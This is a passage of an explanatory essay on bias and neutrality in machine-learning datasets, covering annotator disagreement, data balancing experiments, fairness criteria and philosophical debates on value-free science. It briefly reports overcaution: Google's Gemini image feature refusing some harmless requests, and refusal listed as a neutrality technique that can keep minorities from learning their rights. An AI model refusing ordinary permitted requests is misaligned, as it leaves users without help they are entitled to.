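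But annotators recruited from the affected group still disagree with one another. The three speakers of African American English who read C4 texts for Deas and colleagues largely agreed on whether a native speaker had written a text. Their agreement on whether a language model should produce such text was 0.19, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and their agreement on whether the text reinforced stereotypes was no better than chance. Nguyen and Ploeger mention research suggesting that lived experience matters as well as categories such as race or age, which may partly explain the disagreement.

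### Keeping the disagreement

The simplest alternative to a majority vote is to record the proportion of annotators who chose each label. The comment in the example would be labelled "20% toxic", and the model would learn to predict how divided people will be. In 2022 Aida Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained models to predict each annotator's answer separately. These models predicted majority labels at least as well as models trained only on those labels, so keeping the disagreement doesn't have to make a model less accurate.

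A moderator still has to delete the comment or leave it up. A threshold of 50% of people finding a comment toxic restores the majority vote, and a threshold of 10% would remove much ordinary argument. Jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, lets the developer choose who decides. A model learns to predict how each annotator in the dataset would rate any comment. The developer specifies the makeup of a twelve-person jury, for example six women and four Black members. The program repeatedly fills the seats with matching annotators, predicts their ratings, and takes the median result. When Gordon and colleagues asked practitioners to design juries, those juries changed 14% of the classifications.

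In the example, a jury that matched the annotators would have two or three members of the minority and would let the insult stand. A jury with eight would remove it. Giving extra seats to the people a comment targets is a form of normic diversity, and a developer can defend it on the grounds that those people bear the harm. Someone who cares more about the commenter's freedom to speak might prefer a jury that resembles the site's users. Unlike a majority vote, the method makes this choice visible and easy to change. Its predictions are weaker for groups with few annotators in the dataset, so a developer can seat jurors for whom the model has very little data.

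Preserving annotators' disagreement also costs more, since eleven labels cost eleven times as much as one, and collecting annotators' demographic details creates privacy risks. For photographs of dogs, the extra information is nearly worthless, so a sensible developer would take the majority answer and spend the money on more photographs.

### Preferences from many countries

Chatbot developers also collect labels by showing people two or more answers to the same question and asking which is better. They then train the model to give answers like the preferred ones. These choices affect what a chatbot says about religion, politics or family life, so it matters whose preferences developers collect.

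Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released the PRISM dataset in 2024, after recruiting 1,500 people from 75 countries who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Each rating comes with a profile of the person who gave it, so researchers can check whether different groups rate the same model differently. In 2025, researchers at Meta released Community Alignment, which has almost 200,000 comparisons from people in the United States, India, Brazil, France and Italy. In a related survey of 15,000 people in the same countries, they found that preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models.

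That result shows a limit of recruiting more widely. If all the available answers express similar values, someone who wants a more traditional or more religious answer can't choose one, and the dataset will understate how much people disagree. The Meta researchers therefore had a model generate answers designed to differ from each other, which meant someone had to decide how they should differ.

The developer also has to decide how to combine the preferences. If each of the five countries counts equally, each has 20% of the influence. If each person counts equally, India has about two-thirds and Italy less than 3%. A developer could instead train the model to answer differently in different countries. This seems right for questions about table manners, but it is harder to defend for a question about whether a wife should obey her husband.

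## Does balanced data produce an unbiased system?

Choosing a target for a dataset involves values, but experiments can test whether changing the data gets a model to that target. Suppose everyone agrees that a program for labelling photographs should not connect cooking with women. The obvious remedy is to train it on equal numbers of photographs of women and men cooking. Experiments since 2018 suggest that this kind of remedy often helps, but less than one would expect.

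### Balanced pictures, unequal predictions

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, tested whether balancing data removes bias, using two collections of photographs. COCO has labels for everyday objects and imSitu has labels for actions. The imSitu photographs showed women cooking twice as often as men, and models trained on them predicted cooking three times as often for women as for men. Researchers call this exaggeration "bias amplification".

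To measure amplification, the team trained a program, called an attacker, to guess whether a picture showed a man or a woman from its labels alone. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. A second attacker made the same guess from a recognition model's predictions. Because these predictions contain mistakes, the team added random errors to the labels until they were equally inaccurate. Amplification is the second attacker's accuracy minus the first's. The team then removed pictures until each label appeared about equally often with men and women, and trained new models.

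| Training pictures | Guessing from labels | Guessing from predictions | Amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 60.53% | 70.46% | 9.93 |
| COCO, balanced | 52.85% | 63.22% | 10.37 |
| imSitu, original | 56.46% | 76.93% | 20.47 |
| imSitu, balanced | 53.20% | 74.83% | 21.63 |

Balancing made the predictions less revealing, especially on COCO, but amplification did not fall. Some of the measured amplification may come from the method, since the attackers saw the models' detailed scores but only yes-or-no labels from the datasets. Balancing also cut COCO's training pictures from 22,826 to 6,156, which made the models worse at recognising objects.

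Wang, Zhao and colleagues think the models relied on unlabelled things in the pictures, such as children. Suppose a training set has 1,000 pictures of women and 1,000 of men, and 400 of each show cooking. Children appear in 300 of the women's pictures and 100 of the men's, and 80% of the pictures with children show cooking, compared with 30% of the rest. A model that predicts cooking whenever it detects children will predict it for 300 women and 100 men, even though the labels are balanced. The developer could balance children too, but would first have to think of labelling them, and then do the same for kitchens, aprons and everything else that appears more often with one sex than the other.

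The team got better results by training the recognition model to do its task while making it hard for another program to recover gender from its internal numbers. On COCO, this reduced amplification from 9.93 to 4.57 points with the original pictures, though accuracy fell slightly, and to 2.51 with the balanced ones. Balancing was therefore useful in combination with a change to the training method.

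### "Debiased" words that still cluster by gender

Removing a bias from a model's internal numbers can fail for the same reason. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined two methods for removing gender from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. One of them, which Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues had published in 2016, finds a "gender direction" from pairs such as "he" and "she". If $\vec{g}$ is that direction, with length 1, the method replaces the vector $\vec{w}$ of each supposedly neutral word with

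$$\vec{w}\,' = \vec{w} - (\vec{w} \cdot \vec{g})\,\vec{g}$$

The new vector for "nurse" has no component along the gender direction, so it is no closer to "she" than to "he", which meets the method's definition of unbiased.

But "nurse" was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", because the method had moved all these words in much the same way. Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most strongly male and 500 most strongly female words from before the correction, and had a program sort them into two clusters without using gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original gender 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the correction. For the second method, which is meant to confine gender to a single number during training, the figure was 85.6%. A program that screens résumés could therefore still learn to favour those with typically male words, even without using "he"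 or "she".

### Balancing a billion captioned pictures

These early experiments used small picture collections and a simple kind of language model. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested balancing at a much larger scale. They trained more than 150 CLIP models, some with balancing and some without, most on a billion captioned pictures. Their balancing program works a little like reweighing, but it drops about 10% of the examples instead of changing their weights. The user has to supply the target shares.

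In the experiments, balancing the data reduced two kinds of bias, but in different ways. Representation bias is a general tendency to favour "man" or "woman" when a picture gives no reason for either. It depended mostly on the data used last in training, so balancing only the final 10% of training had a large effect. Association bias links a gender with particular occupations. It depended on how much of the training used balanced data, whether that came first or last. A developer therefore can't expect a short round of extra training on balanced data to remove an occupational stereotype.

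The team also tried to deal with unlabelled cues. A model might link pilots with men because cockpits look like machines, and it has learned elsewhere to link machines with men. In one version of the data, the team also removed the correlation between gender and a list of such cues, including computers and briefcases. This reduced representation bias further but made association bias worse than simple balancing did, probably because the program could not meet all the constraints at once.

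In the largest test, the team trained a newer type of model on 10 billion examples, after filtering out pictures that didn't match their captions. They showed it a man and a woman and asked which one had a given occupation. On one set of faces, the gap between the sexes for the most unequal occupation fell from 38.8 to 29.9 percentage points. This means the model chose one sex about 65% of the time, down from about 69%, when the target was 50%. On two other sets of pictures, the gap fell from 38.2 to 33.7 and from 28.4 to 20.5.

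In the earlier tests, balancing improved classification but made the models worse at matching pictures with captions, because the program had removed many pictures of people. Balancing slightly improved both in the newer type of model, which was trained on more data with the mismatched captions filtered out. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues still conclude that balancing is not enough for fair behaviour and recommend combining it with other methods.

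### Changing what language models read

Retraining a large language model on different data takes a lot of computing, so most research has tried to correct models after training. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, avoided this problem by using small models that learn from about 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old may have heard. One training run took about 30 hours of processor time instead of 500. They measured bias with pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". A model that prefers the stereotype half the time scores 50% and counts as unbiased.

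One experiment used counterfactual data augmentation, adding gender-swapped copies of sentences, which made the text 59% longer and clearly reduced bias. To check that the extra length wasn't responsible, the researchers trained another model on text with the same number of randomly chosen duplicates, and its bias fell only slightly. Deleting the 3.39% of sentences that were toxic or hateful also reduced bias significantly, while deleting the same number of harmless sentences did not have the same effect. When a language model rewrote the toxic sentences politely instead, bias fell surprisingly little, perhaps because the rewriting introduced that model's own biases.

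These controls make the study some of the best evidence that changing the data can make a model less biased. But the models were tiny by current standards, and Trhlik and colleagues say promising methods still need testing on larger ones.

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, studied larger models and found less predictable effects. They compared 25 models, each with about a billion parameters, that differed only in their training text. Removing Reddit from one collection brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests, but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Mixing two collections could produce a higher stereotype score than either did alone (63.5%, against 61.0% and 61.9%). A quality filter that kept the top 10% of documents raised the score on one test by 3.7 points for one collection and lowered it by 1.85 points for another.

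Some of these differences may be due to chance. Yahia and colleagues also compared ten copies of a smaller model that had the same training data and differed only in the random numbers used in training. The copies' overall scores on one test varied by 3.94 points, more than the effect of the filter, and their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.44. A developer who changes the data, trains one model and sees a better score can't be sure the change in data caused the improvement.

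The two studies are compatible because swapping genders changes the association that the test measures, while removing Reddit changes thousands of things at once. Both also found that the early stages matter. In one model that Yahia and colleagues followed closely, most of the bias appeared in the first 7% of the main training run, and later training, including training to follow instructions, changed it little. However, the tests measure which sentence a model assigns a higher probability. A chatbot could assign a stereotype a high probability and still not repeat it to a user.

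### Bias from the model itself

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2021 that bias comes from a model's design as well as its data. For example, developers may compress a model, making it smaller so that it runs on cheaper devices. Even with the same data, compression could make the model much less accurate for a small group, and the developer may not notice because overall accuracy may barely fall.

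The training objective can matter as well. Ferrara gives the example of a route planner that optimises traffic across a city but reduces the number of customers passing shops in some neighbourhoods. Its data may include every group, and the harm comes from the planner's objective and how the streets are connected. *Language Bias in LVLMs* (2026) describes a different kind of bias, in which models that read both text and images rely too much on the text. It attributes this to the models rather than the datasets, partly because a change to the training method still helped after the researchers added 160,000 human-curated captions. This evidence is indirect, and the bias does not concern social groups.

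Making models bigger doesn't reliably reduce bias. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared 194 public image-text models. The correlation between model size and performance was 0.68 on ordinary image recognition, 0.48 on a test with one misleading cue, and 0.05 on a test with several. The size and quality of the training data were more consistently related to how well a model did on the group it handled worst. Design matters, but this comparison gives no reason to stop working on the data.

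### Gemini's images in February 2024

In February 2024, Google added a feature to its Gemini chatbot that generated images of people. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users soon found it produced Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and that it apparently refused to show white people. Google paused the feature about three weeks after launch.

On 23 February, the Google executive Prabhakar Raghavan explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that Google had tuned the feature so that a request for football players or someone walking a dog would produce a range of people. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

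This episode provides little evidence about diversity in training data, though people sometimes cite it in arguments on the subject. Raghavan did not blame the data; he blamed how Google had tuned the product to show variety. A dog walker could be anyone, so a varied set of pictures is a reasonable response to that request. A request for a soldier in Nazi Germany implies a historical population, but the system applied the same rule. More varied training pictures would not have prevented it from applying the rule where it didn't fit.

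### When the right answer differs between groups

Chatbots can make a similar mistake in text. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers too often treat any difference between groups as unfair. It classifies 32 of 37 earlier fairness tests for language models as rewarding models for treating groups alike. Yet the American military draft has applied only to men, and a synagogue may sometimes prefer a Jewish candidate when hiring a director.

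They wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In each set, the correct answer distinguishes between two groups for half of the questions and treats them alike for the other half. One question asks whether a shop that bans headwear may refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap or a hijab. The cap is the right answer, since American law requires employers to make reasonable allowances for religion. Each model gets two scores:

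$$\text{difference awareness} = \frac{\text{correct group chosen}}{\text{all questions where groups differ}}$$

$$\text{contextual awareness} = \frac{\text{correct group chosen}}{\text{correct group chosen} + \text{groups wrongly distinguished}}$$

Suppose a model chooses the correct group for 600 of the 1,000 questions where there is a difference, and wrongly distinguishes between groups in 200 of the questions where they should be treated alike. Its difference awareness is 600 / 1,000 = 0.60. Its contextual awareness, which counts wrong distinctions only on the second set of questions, is 600 / (600 + 200) = 0.75. A model that always answers "no difference" scores zero for difference awareness.

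Wang, Phan and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Two of them, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, scored at least 0.95 on popular fairness tests but seldom above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Telling models to be unbiased usually reduced their difference awareness. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in some occupation would then say that neither sex was.

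Newer models have the same problem, though their scores depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Luna gave the expected answer to 76.8% of the questions that called for affirmative action. When they told it to give an unbiased answer free of stereotypes, this fell to 4.8%. They argue that models can recognise relevant differences but tend to default to equal treatment because it is an easier rule. Asking the model to decide first whether group membership was relevant raised the score to 89.7%. But its accuracy on the whole set, including the questions where equal treatment was correct, fell from 60% to 52%, so the model was mostly distinguishing between groups more often. Zhang and colleagues also allowed only one-letter answers, which may understate what a model can do when allowed to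 reason before answering.

Wording affects small models too. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) reports that one small Llama model's difference-awareness score on a single set of questions ranged from 0.015 to 0.444 across 22 ways of asking them.

Four of the eight sets are about facts, such as the law or the make-up of an occupation, and the other four depend on values. One question is whether there should be a greater effort to increase the number of Black or White management analysts, and the correct answer in the key is Black. Someone who opposes affirmative action would mark "neither" as correct. Wang, Phan and colleagues accept this and let users choose the sets that fit their own values. A low score on a values-based set is therefore evidence of a fault only to people who share the values in the key.

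### What more diverse data can cure

Adding more diverse data works best when a model was trained on too few examples of a group, as can happen with software that analyses faces. Stereotypes are harder to remove this way. A model trained on millions of examples of both women and men may still link one sex with certain jobs through clothes, objects and nearby words. Balancing the data can weaken the link, but equal numbers don't guarantee equal treatment, so the developer has to test what the model does.

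Adding variety is the wrong approach when a model should reflect a real difference between two groups. If a developer added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence to a training set, the set would contain as many statements that the American draft applied to women as statements that it applied to men. As with executives and truck drivers, a developer who swapped the sentences about nurses but not those about the draft would need a reason for treating them differently.

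## Can bias mitigation still be neutral in some useful sense?

Someone can accept that every dataset needs a target and still defend neutrality. The survey statistician did so by saying that her own arithmetic gave nobody an advantage. Others would leave the data alone, look for the one correct definition of fairness, or accept rough neutrality.

### Can engineers leave the values to somebody else?

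The simplest defence of neutrality is that the public or a client sets the goal, and engineers meet it without adding their own values. Scientists have long had a similar "value-free ideal", which allows moral and political values to influence which questions they study, but not whether they accept an answer. To decide whether to accept an answer, they may use only epistemic values, such as accuracy, consistency and simplicity.

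The best-known objection is the argument from inductive risk, which the philosopher Richard Rudner made in 1953. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and Rudner argued that this depends on "how serious a mistake would be". Johnson's *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* applies the argument to software that detects human shapes. An accuracy of 75% might be tolerable if the software turns on the lights in an office, but not if it stops a car from hitting pedestrians. Heather Douglas, who took up Rudner's argument in 2000, added that scientists must also consider how much authority their statements carry.

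The same problem arises when a developer filters data. Suppose a detector estimates a probability *p* that a web page is in English. Let *A* be the harm of keeping a page that isn't in English, and *B* the harm of dropping one that is. Keeping the page does less expected harm if

$$(1-p)A < pB, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p > \frac{A}{A+B}$$

If keeping a foreign page is as bad as losing an English one, the developer should keep every page that is more than 50% likely to be English. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold should be 99%. Meta chose 50%, and the builders of C4 chose 99%. They may never have weighed the two mistakes this way, and a detector's scores aren't always accurate probabilities. But anyone who sets a threshold is in effect deciding how bad one mistake is compared with the other.

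A common response, usually credited to Richard Jeffrey, is that scientists should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do with them. The makers of COMPAS could say that they only supply risk scores. A judge might use the same score to refuse bail or to offer a defendant help. A dataset builder could likewise publish the detector's score for each page and let users choose the threshold.

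Rudner had already answered that a scientist who assigns a probability *p* to a hypothesis is accepting another hypothesis, that the probability is *p*, and could be wrong about that too. Defenders reply that stating a degree of confidence in a hypothesis is different from accepting it. Johnson allows that this reply may work better for computers than for people, who are bad at holding exact probabilities. But she points out that most programs go on to classify people, and that risk scores influence judges.

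Engineers can leave many of these value judgements to the client. The client can say how bad each mistake would be, and the engineer can calculate the threshold from that. This conditional neutrality is useful because a second engineer can check whether the threshold follows from the client's figures. But the client has to know there is a decision to make. A company that asks for "an unbiased hiring tool" hasn't said whether applicants' choice of job should count as an explanation for a gap in acceptance rates. An engineer who decides that without asking is no longer even conditionally neutral.

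### Do values enter the algorithm itself?

Johnson thinks values also enter the design of the algorithm. She sets aside commercial pressure and careless work, and asks whether even a superhuman engineer could build a value-free program. A learning program needs assumptions that go beyond its data, a key point in the functional account of bias. A defender of the value-free ideal would say the engineer should choose these assumptions on epistemic grounds alone.

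Drawing on the philosopher Helen Longino, she replies that choosing the epistemic grounds can itself be political. Someone who wants new theories to agree with accepted ones will tend to preserve any prejudices those contain, while someone who prefers novel theories may be trying to escape them.

Johnson's example for simplicity is the sleeping drug Ambien, which American regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for both sexes. About twenty years later, research showed that doctors had been prescribing women nearly twice as much as they should. Many women still had enough in their bodies the next morning to impair their driving. According to Johnson, the original researchers had kept things simple by treating the male body as the standard.

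The example supports her only in part. The dose was wrong for women by the ordinary standard of accuracy, so people can object to it without appealing to a political value. But as with Kodak's film, someone had to think of checking for the error.

Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in Machine Learning*, considers some of these arguments hasty. A program needs assumptions, but they can simply be beliefs about the subject. A chemist who believes that every crystalline substance has one characteristic form can infer the form of a salt from a few samples, and her reason for the assumption is epistemic. His main example is a program for reading handwritten digits that Yann LeCun and colleagues described in 1989. They knew something about shapes, so they designed it on the assumption that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image is probably worth detecting in other parts.

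Some general learning rules also have a mathematical justification. Suppose a program picks, from a limited enough set of models, the one that makes the fewest errors on its training examples. With enough examples, that model will probably do almost as well on new cases as the best model in the set, if the new cases come from the same source. Sterkenburg sees no obvious place for politics in the proof. He adds that if our assumptions about the future have no ultimate justification, as David Hume argued, it doesn't follow that moral values can supply one.

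But Sterkenburg accepts much of the conclusion. LeCun's team could not train their network by directly minimising the number of misread digits, so they minimised a squared error instead, and they made several other choices partly because the results were easier to compute. Nothing they knew about digits required these choices. Sterkenburg leaves open whether convenience should count alongside moral and social values. It probably shouldn't in a dispute about neutrality, since an engineer can save computing time without favouring anybody. Sterkenburg doesn't try to answer the argument from inductive risk, and he doubts that designing an algorithm can be cleanly separated from choosing its goal.

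This disagreement matters less for datasets than it might seem, because both philosophers set aside the choice of training data. LeCun's digits came from envelopes that passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. Sterkenburg accepts that treating these digits as representative enough for the purpose probably took a judgement that wasn't purely epistemic. LeCun and colleagues noted that their program failed on some writing styles missing from the training set.

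### Is data "as found" a neutral default?

Nobody had rebalanced the Buffalo envelopes, and some people would call leaving such data alone neutral. On this view, only someone who alters a dataset needs a reason, because unaltered data reflect the world and not the developer's opinions.

But even a dataset left "as found" depends on somebody's decision about where to look. Suppose a developer downloads pictures of chief executives from business news sites, where 20% of them show women, and from a stock-photo site, where 50% do, and doesn't add or remove anything afterwards. If she takes 9,000 pictures from the news sites and 1,000 from the stock-photo site, 23% of her dataset shows women, compared with 35% if she takes 5,000 from each.

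Leaving data alone also has foreseeable effects. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that taking no action favours whichever side is already stronger. A developer who takes no action need not want that side to win, but if she knows what a model will learn from the data, she has decided to accept it. Johnson describes the choice as one between a program that inherits unjust social patterns and one that abandons them but predicts the present world less well.

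Leaving the data alone can still be a good rule. A linguist who studies how people wrote online in 2019 needs the original text, and a company that follows the rule has fewer opportunities to shape a dataset to suit its owners. These reasons support the rule for some purposes, but anyone who adopts it still has to defend it against the reasons for correcting the data.

### Hedden's coins

If only one definition of fairness were correct, developers would have much less to choose when criteria conflict. Hedden (2021) comes close to this view in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, arguing that at most one of the eleven statistical criteria he examines, calibration within groups, is necessary for a fair prediction.

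Hedden's argument uses an imaginary case. Each person receives a random coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then goes at random into room A or room B. A program has to predict whose coin will land heads. It uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if that number is above 0.5. It ignores the room, and no other program could be expected to do better. He considers the program perfectly fair.

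In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest, the results are as follows:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 (30%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
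| False negative rate | 1 of 10 (10%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Heads predictions that are correct | 9 of 12 (75%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| All errors | 4 of 20 (20%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |

The base rates are the same in both rooms, so they can't explain the gaps. The program makes more mistakes about people in room B because their coins are closer to even and so harder to predict. Ten of the eleven criteria fail, but calibration holds because a score of 0.6 would mean a 60% chance of heads in either room.

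Hedden accepts that unequal error rates may still be evidence that something is wrong, and that a calibrated algorithm can be unfair in other ways. He also thinks the best remedy for an unjust result often lies outside the algorithm. For instance, if a congestion charge hurts poor drivers, a city could keep the charge while the government cuts income tax for people on low pay.

One reply is that the coins are too unlike people. *People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023) summarises a paper Hertweck wrote with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. The label on a coin describes that coin, and one could check it by tossing the coin a thousand times. A machine-learning program has to predict what one person will do from records of other people. The rejected criteria might therefore still be necessary for most real systems, even though they aren't necessary for every possible one. Hedden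 tried to extend his case to real behaviour, such as defaulting on a loan, but he assumed that each person's score is exactly right and that people still go into the rooms at random. The second assumption doesn't hold for race, because people aren't assigned a race at random after their life chances have been settled.

Calibration has its own problem, because people belong to many groups at once. Suppose a bank's program gives 400 loan applicants the same 50% chance of repaying:

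| | Women who repay | Men who repay | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Younger | 30 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| All ages | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

A credit score can be calibrated for women and men, and for older and younger people, yet greatly understate how likely older women are to repay. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that for this reason calibration can't guarantee that a score "means the same" for everyone. Only a perfect predictor could be calibrated for every group, since for any other predictor one can define a group made up of the people it got wrong. Developers who adopt calibration, the one criterion that the coin case doesn't rule out, must therefore still choose which groups to calibrate for.

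Others reject more of Hedden's approach. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* disputes that calibration is necessary for fairness, because we don't think ordinary hiring is unfair when it lacks calibration. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that an algorithm's statistics are a poor guide to what happens to people, so we have to examine the organisation that uses it.

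The coin case shows that a failed metric isn't proof of discrimination, which is useful to know when a toolkit offers 70 of them. But even if calibration were the one correct criterion, choosing it would involve a moral judgement. The coin case is convincing because most people judge that it is fair to go by someone's own coin and ignore the room, and that judgement is moral even if hardly anyone disputes it. If there is a correct answer about fairness, developers can be right or wrong about it, but they still can't reach it without considering what people are owed. Calibration also doesn't determine which outcome to predict. A score could be calibrated for the cost of care in every group and still underrate the medical needs of Black patients.

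### Can a system be roughly neutral?

Fisher and colleagues take neutrality to mean not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that nobody can fully achieve it. There is no neutral point between left and right, because a moderate view is also a political view. Neutrality is also hard to verify, since people's intentions are hidden and the consequences of a policy are uncertain. But they adopt the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it. These apply at three levels: a single answer, one system's overall behaviour, and all the AI systems people use.

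| Level | Technique | What it involves | A drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | Declining to answer | Members of a minority may not learn their rights |
| Answer | Avoidance | Saying something related instead | The reply can confuse people or hint at a view |
| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | Giving all reasonable views | Someone must decide which are reasonable |
| Answer | Output transparency | Labelling a one-sided answer as such | The answer can still persuade |
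| System | Uniform neutrality | Treating users and similar topics alike | Users can't get advice suited to them |
| System | Reflective neutrality | Mirroring each user's views | Users may hear only what they already believe |
| System | System transparency | Publishing the system's leanings | Users who know about a bias can still be swayed |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Offering systems with different leanings | Some may spread misinformation |

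Fisher and colleagues compare the techniques on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control. They judge that uniform neutrality has four of these qualities and each other technique has three, so a developer has to give up at least one whichever technique they choose.

They also tested how models available in early 2025 answered different kinds of question. When asked for a political opinion, GPT-4o presented several views 99.3% of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side in about 21% of its answers. The team thought models should give direct answers to questions about the rights in the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so they marked Claude 3.5 Sonnet down for presenting several views on 68.8% of those questions. The declaration includes rights to social security and paid holidays, and someone who considers these a matter for party politics would have preferred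 Claude's answers. The team acknowledge that their choice of desired answers was subjective.

Most of the techniques concern what a system tells its users, but some also apply to datasets. A developer could collect texts from all the reasonable sides of a dispute. It could also publish what Fisher and colleagues call a "political nutrition label", which would describe a system's leanings and the data and people those leanings might come from. Fisher and colleagues don't settle who should decide what goes on the label.

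Approximation is the most useful of these defences, because people can often agree that one dataset is less one-sided than another without agreeing on what perfect neutrality would be. If a collection of essays on abortion has 95 from one side and 5 from the other, nearly everyone can see that adding essays from the smaller side would make it more even-handed. Agreement is harder at 60 to 40, because whether adding more would help depends on whether the target is equal numbers or a match with public opinion.

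### The bias paradox

If every dataset reflects somebody's values, a critic of neutrality who calls one biased may seem to be saying only that it doesn't reflect her own. Louise Antony, who defends the functional account of bias, calls this problem the "bias paradox". She was thinking of feminists who accuse scientists of male bias while denying that anyone can be free of bias.

Antony proposes judging a bias by whether it leads people to the truth. This test works well for questions such as how many nurses are women, but it is less useful for deciding what an image search for "chief executive" should show.

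Longino argues that objectivity belongs to communities rather than to individuals. A community is objective to the extent that its members can publish criticism, change their views in response to it, appeal to shared standards and treat one another as intellectual equals. Nobody has to be free of values, because people with different values will notice different assumptions. For example, anyone who doubted the Gender Shades audit's charge of bias could examine the published error rates, so the charge was more than an expression of the auditors' values.

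Longino also holds that a community must cultivate dissenting voices, and many philosophers have used this claim to argue for including women and minorities in science. In 2011 D. Hicks pointed out that it seems to support including Nazi race scientists equally well. Dataset builders face a milder version of this problem. If varied annotators make labels more objective, a developer may wonder whether to recruit racists too.

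In *Pernicious diversity, neutrality, and right values*, Hicks reviews the main replies. Kirstin Borgerson and others argue that racist scientists have failed to meet Longino's requirement that people respond to criticism. Hicks objects that this could lead to endless argument over who has ignored whom, since researchers who attribute racial inequality to genes say that their opponents ignore them. Hicks also thinks the reply misses the point, because a Nazi who listened politely to criticism would still be a Nazi. Borgerson has accepted that Longino's view lets bigots express their opinions. Kristina Rolin argues that racist ideologies violate the requirement of intellectual equality, since they deny people authority because of who they are.

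Hicks agrees with Rolin that the solution has to appeal to equality, but considers this a controversial moral commitment rather than a neutral rule of debate. Relational equality, which means that nobody stands above anyone else in a social hierarchy, counts against admitting the race scientist, but formal equality would admit him because it gives everyone the same opportunity to join in. Hicks wants funders and journals to ask for stronger justification when research is likely to harm people, but doesn't call for a ban on racist research. By the same reasoning, a developer could use a racist annotator's labels to study disagreement without using them to decide what a filter removes.

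Hicks also distinguishes being value-neutral from being value-free. Work can rely on values and still be neutral if hardly anyone disputes them. A developer who removes people's passwords from a dataset is acting on a concern for privacy, but few would accuse her of taking sides. This sense of neutrality is useful but limited, because most of the choices people argue about involve values they don't share. Hicks points out that in those cases an appeal to neutrality is also controversial. In the dispute over affirmative action, one side considers it neutral to ignore race, while the other thinks ignoring race preserves existing inequalities.

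Hicks's case against Nazi science is convincing because hardly any reader doubts the moral verdict. The argument is harder to apply where people disagree about which views are pernicious, because a community that can marginalize views needs some way to decide which ones to marginalize.

### Who should choose?

Experts could make these decisions. Johnson proposes ethical review boards for machine learning, modelled on the boards that approve research on human subjects. People trained in statistics and ethics are more likely to notice that a threshold or an explanatory attribute involves a choice. They can also say what each option would do, such as how many more mistakes about a large group would be needed to equalise error rates. But this knowledge doesn't give them a special right to decide whether equal error rates are worth the extra mistakes, and the public can't vote them out.

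The people a system affects have a stronger claim, because they live with its mistakes and often know things its developers don't. But they don't all agree, as the three speakers of African American English who read C4 texts showed. A system also usually affects more than one group. A toxicity filter, for instance, affects both the people insulted by comments and the people who write them.

Elected bodies can claim to speak for everyone, which matters most when the state uses a system on people who can't refuse, as courts and the police do. Hedden suggests that public bodies may have stricter duties to combat inequality than private companies, and notes that a company selling a risk score can't rewrite the laws under which judges use it. But majorities can neglect minorities, a worry Fisher and colleagues also raise about letting users vote on a model's answers.

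Hicks doubts that any one group should have a privileged position, and compares moral inquiry to science, in which theorists, practitioners and the public all play a part. Some division of the work seems sensible. A company that makes a program for sorting holiday photographs can reasonably decide for itself, since unhappy customers can stop using the program. For police face recognition, a legislature could decide how many wrongful arrests to risk for each suspect found, after hearing from people the police have wrongly arrested and from engineers who can estimate the error rates. The legislature could not anticipate every duplicate photograph or doubtful label, so the people who build the dataset would still have to make many smaller choices and explain them.

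## What happens when law requires unbiased or neutral AI?

Governments have begun to make some of these choices themselves. The European Union's AI Act sets rules for the data used to develop "high-risk" systems, such as programs that rank job applicants or help to diagnose disease. In the United States, President Trump has told federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, a requirement that mainly concerns a model's output rather than its training data.

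### Article 10 of the AI Act

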